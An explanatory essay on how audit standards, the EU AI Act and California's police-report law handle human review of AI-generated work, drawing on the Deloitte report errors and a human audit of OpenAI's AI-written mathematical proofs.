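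In 2026 Deloitte had to answer for another Australian report, on a possible merger of universities in Western Australia. This time the firm had disclosed using generative AI to gather and summarise research and to proofread. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks Deloitte compensation over report errors* describes invented references and totals that were wrong by hundreds of millions of dollars. One scenario listed costs of A$514 million and A$145 million but gave their total as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. It isn't known whether AI caused the arithmetic errors, but a reviewer with no knowledge of universities could have caught them by checking the sums. The state government was told that the errors didn't affect the report's conclusions. It demanded its A$166,000 back and suspended Deloitte from most state contracts for three months, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from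 WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

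## What audit standards and laws ask of the human reviewer

Deloitte has not said who checked the AI-completed citations in its Australian report. If the work had been an audit of a company listed in the United States, the file would have had to show who reviewed it and when. Rules on human review mostly make a named person responsible and require some record that the review took place. The US and British audit regulators, the EU's AI Act and California's law on AI-written police reports differ in how much they expect of that person, but none of them requires anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

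### US audit standards

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US-listed companies. Its supervision standard, *AS 1201*, makes the partner in charge of an audit responsible for reviewing the team's work. Other team members can help, but the partner remains fully responsible. Reviewers evaluate whether the team did the work and documented it, whether the work achieved its purpose, and whether the results support the conclusions. The partner must personally review enough of the file to determine that significant judgements were appropriate and that the evidence supports the audit report.

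A second standard, PCAOB's *AS 1215*, requires the audit file to show who did the work, who reviewed it and when, clearly enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to follow. Supervisors must finish their reviews before the firm releases its report. The firm then has 14 days to assemble the final file, which it must keep for seven years. After those 14 days, it may add documents but not remove any. An oral explanation alone cannot fill a gap found later in the file. An amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026, but the requirement to name the reviewer and date the review is already in force.

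Neither standard has special rules for AI. The PCAOB's recent amendments on technology-assisted analysis don't specifically cover it either, according to CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*, so firms assume that the existing standards permit it. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) reports that some firms hold whoever uses an AI tool responsible for the result and expect supervisors to review AI-assisted work as diligently as any other. These are the firms' policies, not PCAOB rules. The usual level of diligence may also be low, since the managers who checked budgets and job descriptions missed most of the planted errors regardless of who they thought had written the drafts.

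The documentation standard requires auditors to keep information they have identified on a significant issue if it contradicts their final conclusion. If an AI's draft concluded that a loan was unlikely to be repaid and the auditor decided otherwise, the auditor would probably have to keep the draft in the file. But if the auditor accepted the AI's conclusion without checking it, there would be no contradiction to record.

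A separate PCAOB standard, QC 1000, comes closest to requiring a check on whether reviews work, because firms must evaluate every year whether their quality-control systems are effective. It also takes effect on 15 December, with amendments that the PCAOB (2026) adopted in September and the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved on 2 November, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. A firm could meet the annual evaluation requirement partly by testing its reviewers, but evaluating a whole system is very different from counting the errors a partner missed.

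Vien also reports that the PCAOB's chair plans to focus inspections more on these systems and less on individual audit files. That could encourage firms to fix general weaknesses. But outsiders could also end up re-examining fewer files, and re-examining them is one of the few ways to discover that a properly signed and dated review missed something.

### British guidance on what to check

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on generative and agentic AI in March 2026, under which the human auditor remains accountable. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator.

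The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is much more specific than the US standards about what a reviewer should look for. It lists five kinds of fault in AI output: invented information, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. Reviewers should be competent to spot the likely faults, which sometimes requires a specialist. They should check whether the output is complete, accurate, suitable for its purpose, and consistent with itself and with what they know about the company. They should also be aware of automation bias.

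The guidance suggests that reviewers may form an independent view to compare with the AI's. For example, an auditor could read the board minutes that an AI has summarised, or list the risks of misstatement in the accounts before comparing that list with the AI's. This is a good way to find omissions. But the FRC leaves the nature and extent of the review to the firm's professional judgement, so an auditor can follow the guidance without doing either.

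The FRC also describes how firms can test an AI tool before allowing its use, including on unusual cases, and monitor its failures afterwards. If the tool consistently does well, a lighter review may be appropriate. This directs effort to the tools that need it most, but a better tool makes fewer errors, and rare errors are easier to miss, as in airport screening. The FRC recognises that reviewers may not reliably catch some faults, and suggests that firms consider stricter rules on using the tool in such cases. However, the testing it describes mainly covers the tool rather than the people who review its output.

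According to FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), auditors must document their use of AI tools on the audit file, though firms can centrally store much of the information about how a tool works. In the 2026 guidance's example, where an AI tool summarises board minutes, the auditor records that they used the tool and how its output affected their further work and conclusions. An auditor could write that record without comparing the summary with the minutes.

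The body that sets international auditing standards published the first of four guides in November, according to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026). The guides create no new requirements, and the one on using and overseeing AI during an audit is due in 2027.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the only binding rule of the four that mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include systems that evaluate students' learning but not, in general, tools for auditing company accounts. The company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable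 them to remain aware of automation bias.

Other articles require the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs record what the system did, but they may show little about how closely anyone checked it.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must record who verified it. If the two really work separately, their disagreements could show how reliable the checking is, which isn't possible with a single approval.

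The word "effectively" in Article 14 seems to require oversight that works, but the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Skitka's experiments also showed that people who are able to overrule a system don't always know when to do so.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education and hiring. An organisation should therefore check the Act's current text before assuming that Article 14 already applies to it.

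### California's disclosure, signature and first draft

California's law on AI-written police reports, SB 524, became law on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires every police agency in the state to have a policy that makes AI-assisted reports identify each AI program used and include the statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The law covers drafts based on camera recordings and dictated reports that generative AI has enhanced.

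The reviewer is the officer who prepared the report, who must sign to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true and correct. The law places no duty on the supervisor who approves the report. However, supervisors can learn from the notice that AI was used, which those in the blind study of police reports could not tell on their own.

The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on. The law does not treat drafts as the officer's statement, so correcting a draft does not change the officer's account.

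As enacted, California's SB 524 does not require agencies to keep every draft or record who made changes, although the law firm LCW's summary, *SB 524 creates recordkeeping requirements for AI assisted police reports*, states that it requires both. The California Legislature (2025) narrowed the record-keeping requirements before it passed the bill. LCW gives 1 January 2026 as the deadline for agencies to adopt their policies.

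### What the records can prove

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who accepted responsibility for the report | Whether they read it |
| AI's first draft, kept with the final report | Which words changed | Whether anyone checked the words that stayed the same |
| Edit log | Who made each change and when, including changes later undone | Whether a reviewer who changed nothing was reading |

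An edit log that also records when the officer opened and approved the draft can reveal a review that was too short, but a long review was not necessarily careful.

The first draft is more valuable than it looks, because it makes it possible to measure recall. Suppose a department compares 50 first drafts with the camera footage and finds 40 errors, of which officers corrected 24 before signing:

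recall = 24 ÷ 40 = 0.60

With only the signed reports, the department would find the 16 remaining errors but couldn't tell how many the drafts had contained. The officers could have caught none of 16 errors or 90% of 160. Comparing both versions with the footage can also reveal correct statements that an officer changed into false ones. It can't reveal errors about things the camera didn't record, such as what an officer saw outside its view.

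California therefore doesn't require agencies to test whether review works, although they must keep much of what they would need to do so. Such a test need not be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists reports that police in Boulder, Colorado, tried a monthly audit that compared AI-generated reports with video footage. In US audits, no rule explicitly requires firms to keep the first AI draft of a working paper, so an inspector may see only the reviewed version.

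### The case for procedural rules

Procedural rules are easy to enforce. An inspector can see within minutes that a file doesn't name a reviewer, or that the review happened after the firm released its report. It is harder to check whether the reviewer missed any errors, because the inspector has to redo part of the audit to find them.

A rule based on results would also be hard to write fairly. Even a careful reviewer misses some errors, and the FRC notes that audits provide reasonable, not absolute, assurance. Punishing every missed error would punish careful reviewers who were unlucky as well as careless ones. Requiring a minimum score on errors planted as a test would avoid this, but firms might then plant errors that are easy to find.

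A named reviewer also gives a client, court or regulator someone to question. In the Deloitte case, a dated record of who had checked the citations would have helped the client find out whether the firm had skipped the check or done it badly, though it would not have made the citations correct.

The main objection is that an inattentive review can satisfy these rules. A partner who signs and dates a file without reading it may escape notice, while a missing date is a violation that is easy to prove against the firm, even if the partner read everything.

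Certifying a report can make an error in it more harmful, because readers assume that someone has checked the facts. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a memo from the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, about an otherwise excellent AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who hadn't been at the scene. The memo warns police that an officer who testifies that such a report is accurate "will be proven wrong". Defence lawyers could bring up the error for years whenever that officer testifies.

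That threat gives officers a good reason to read before they sign, but it depends on someone discovering the error. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that the police report is often the only official account of an incident, and that it influences charges, pretrial detention and plea bargains. Minor cases especially get little further investigation, and a defendant who accepts a plea bargain may never have a lawyer question the officer in court. With so little outside checking, these cases depend most on the officer's review before signing.

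### The review record for OpenAI's proofs

Reviewers can leave a more informative record than a signature. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that one of its models had proved. The model also wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. People still had to judge whether the Lean statements meant the same as the published theorems, whether the written arguments were complete, and whether earlier mathematicians were properly credited. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a voluntary project that examined these questions.

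The project asked reviewers to state what they had checked, any conflicts of interest, how AI had helped them and what remained uncertain. It distinguishes between reviews that people wrote without significant AI help, reviews they wrote with it, and AI analyses that a person checked and adopted. If the record doesn't show which category a review belongs to, it stays unclassified.

The project produced 18 reports on individual chapters, with one to three per chapter. Sienicki and Sienicki do not count these as 18 independent verifications, because the reports differ in depth and may not come from 18 different people. The reports identify no mathematical error in the main results that has survived further examination. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish failing to find errors from fully checking the proof.

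Some of the reports contain evidence that the reviewer did the work. One reviewer of the first chapter independently calculated a constant on which the result depends:

½ × log₂(2π ÷ e) ≈ 0.6044

The same reviewer accepted the rest of the argument as consistent but did not claim to have rederived every estimate, so a reader knows which part was checked independently. An auditor who lists a company's risks before seeing the AI's list, as the FRC suggests, could leave similar evidence by keeping both lists on file.

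The record can also preserve a disagreement that a simple approval would hide. Two people reviewed the eighth chapter, and neither found a confirmed error. One recommended minor revisions, while the other wanted major ones because several steps were too compressed to check independently. Sienicki and Sienicki classify this chapter as "verification incomplete" and decline to average the two recommendations.

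The project also records how much of a published result later research supports. A mathematician named Song proved a stronger version of the seventh chapter's main result, which implies OpenAI's version if the definitions and assumptions match, so Song's work supports the whole result. Another mathematician, Zhou, working with AI help, independently disproved the conjecture that OpenAI's model had disproved in the fourth chapter. Zhou found one pair of counterexamples, whereas the model had constructed an infinite family, so Zhou's work supports only part of that result. Simply counting both as verifications would hide this difference.

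Reviewers can also raise mistaken objections. An early review of the sixth chapter reported an apparently serious error in a condition about the probability of failure. The published formula marked failure with a bar over one symbol, but the software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewer's objection, though plausible, was to a condition about success. The project withdrew the objection and kept the explanation on record. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that future reports identify the exact version of the manuscript the reviewer used, which would make such mistakes easier to trace.

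The scheme relies on reviewers to describe their work honestly, but a careless reviewer could write a convincing statement of scope or ask an AI to write one. Some reviewers wrote their reports before the project published its assessment form on 15 August. Sienicki and Sienicki organised the project and contributed reviews, including the mistaken one, and they acknowledge that they are not independent of it. Without seeded errors, nobody can calculate what share of the flaws the reviewers caught.

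A police officer who files several reports in a shift couldn't write the kind of review a mathematician would for each one, but could replace a general certification with two sentences, such as "I compared the suspect's statements with the footage from 02:10 to 09:30. I did not check the times." A supervisor could test the first sentence by watching about seven minutes of video, and a prosecutor would know from the second that the times still needed checking. However, officers might start pasting the same two sentences into every report.
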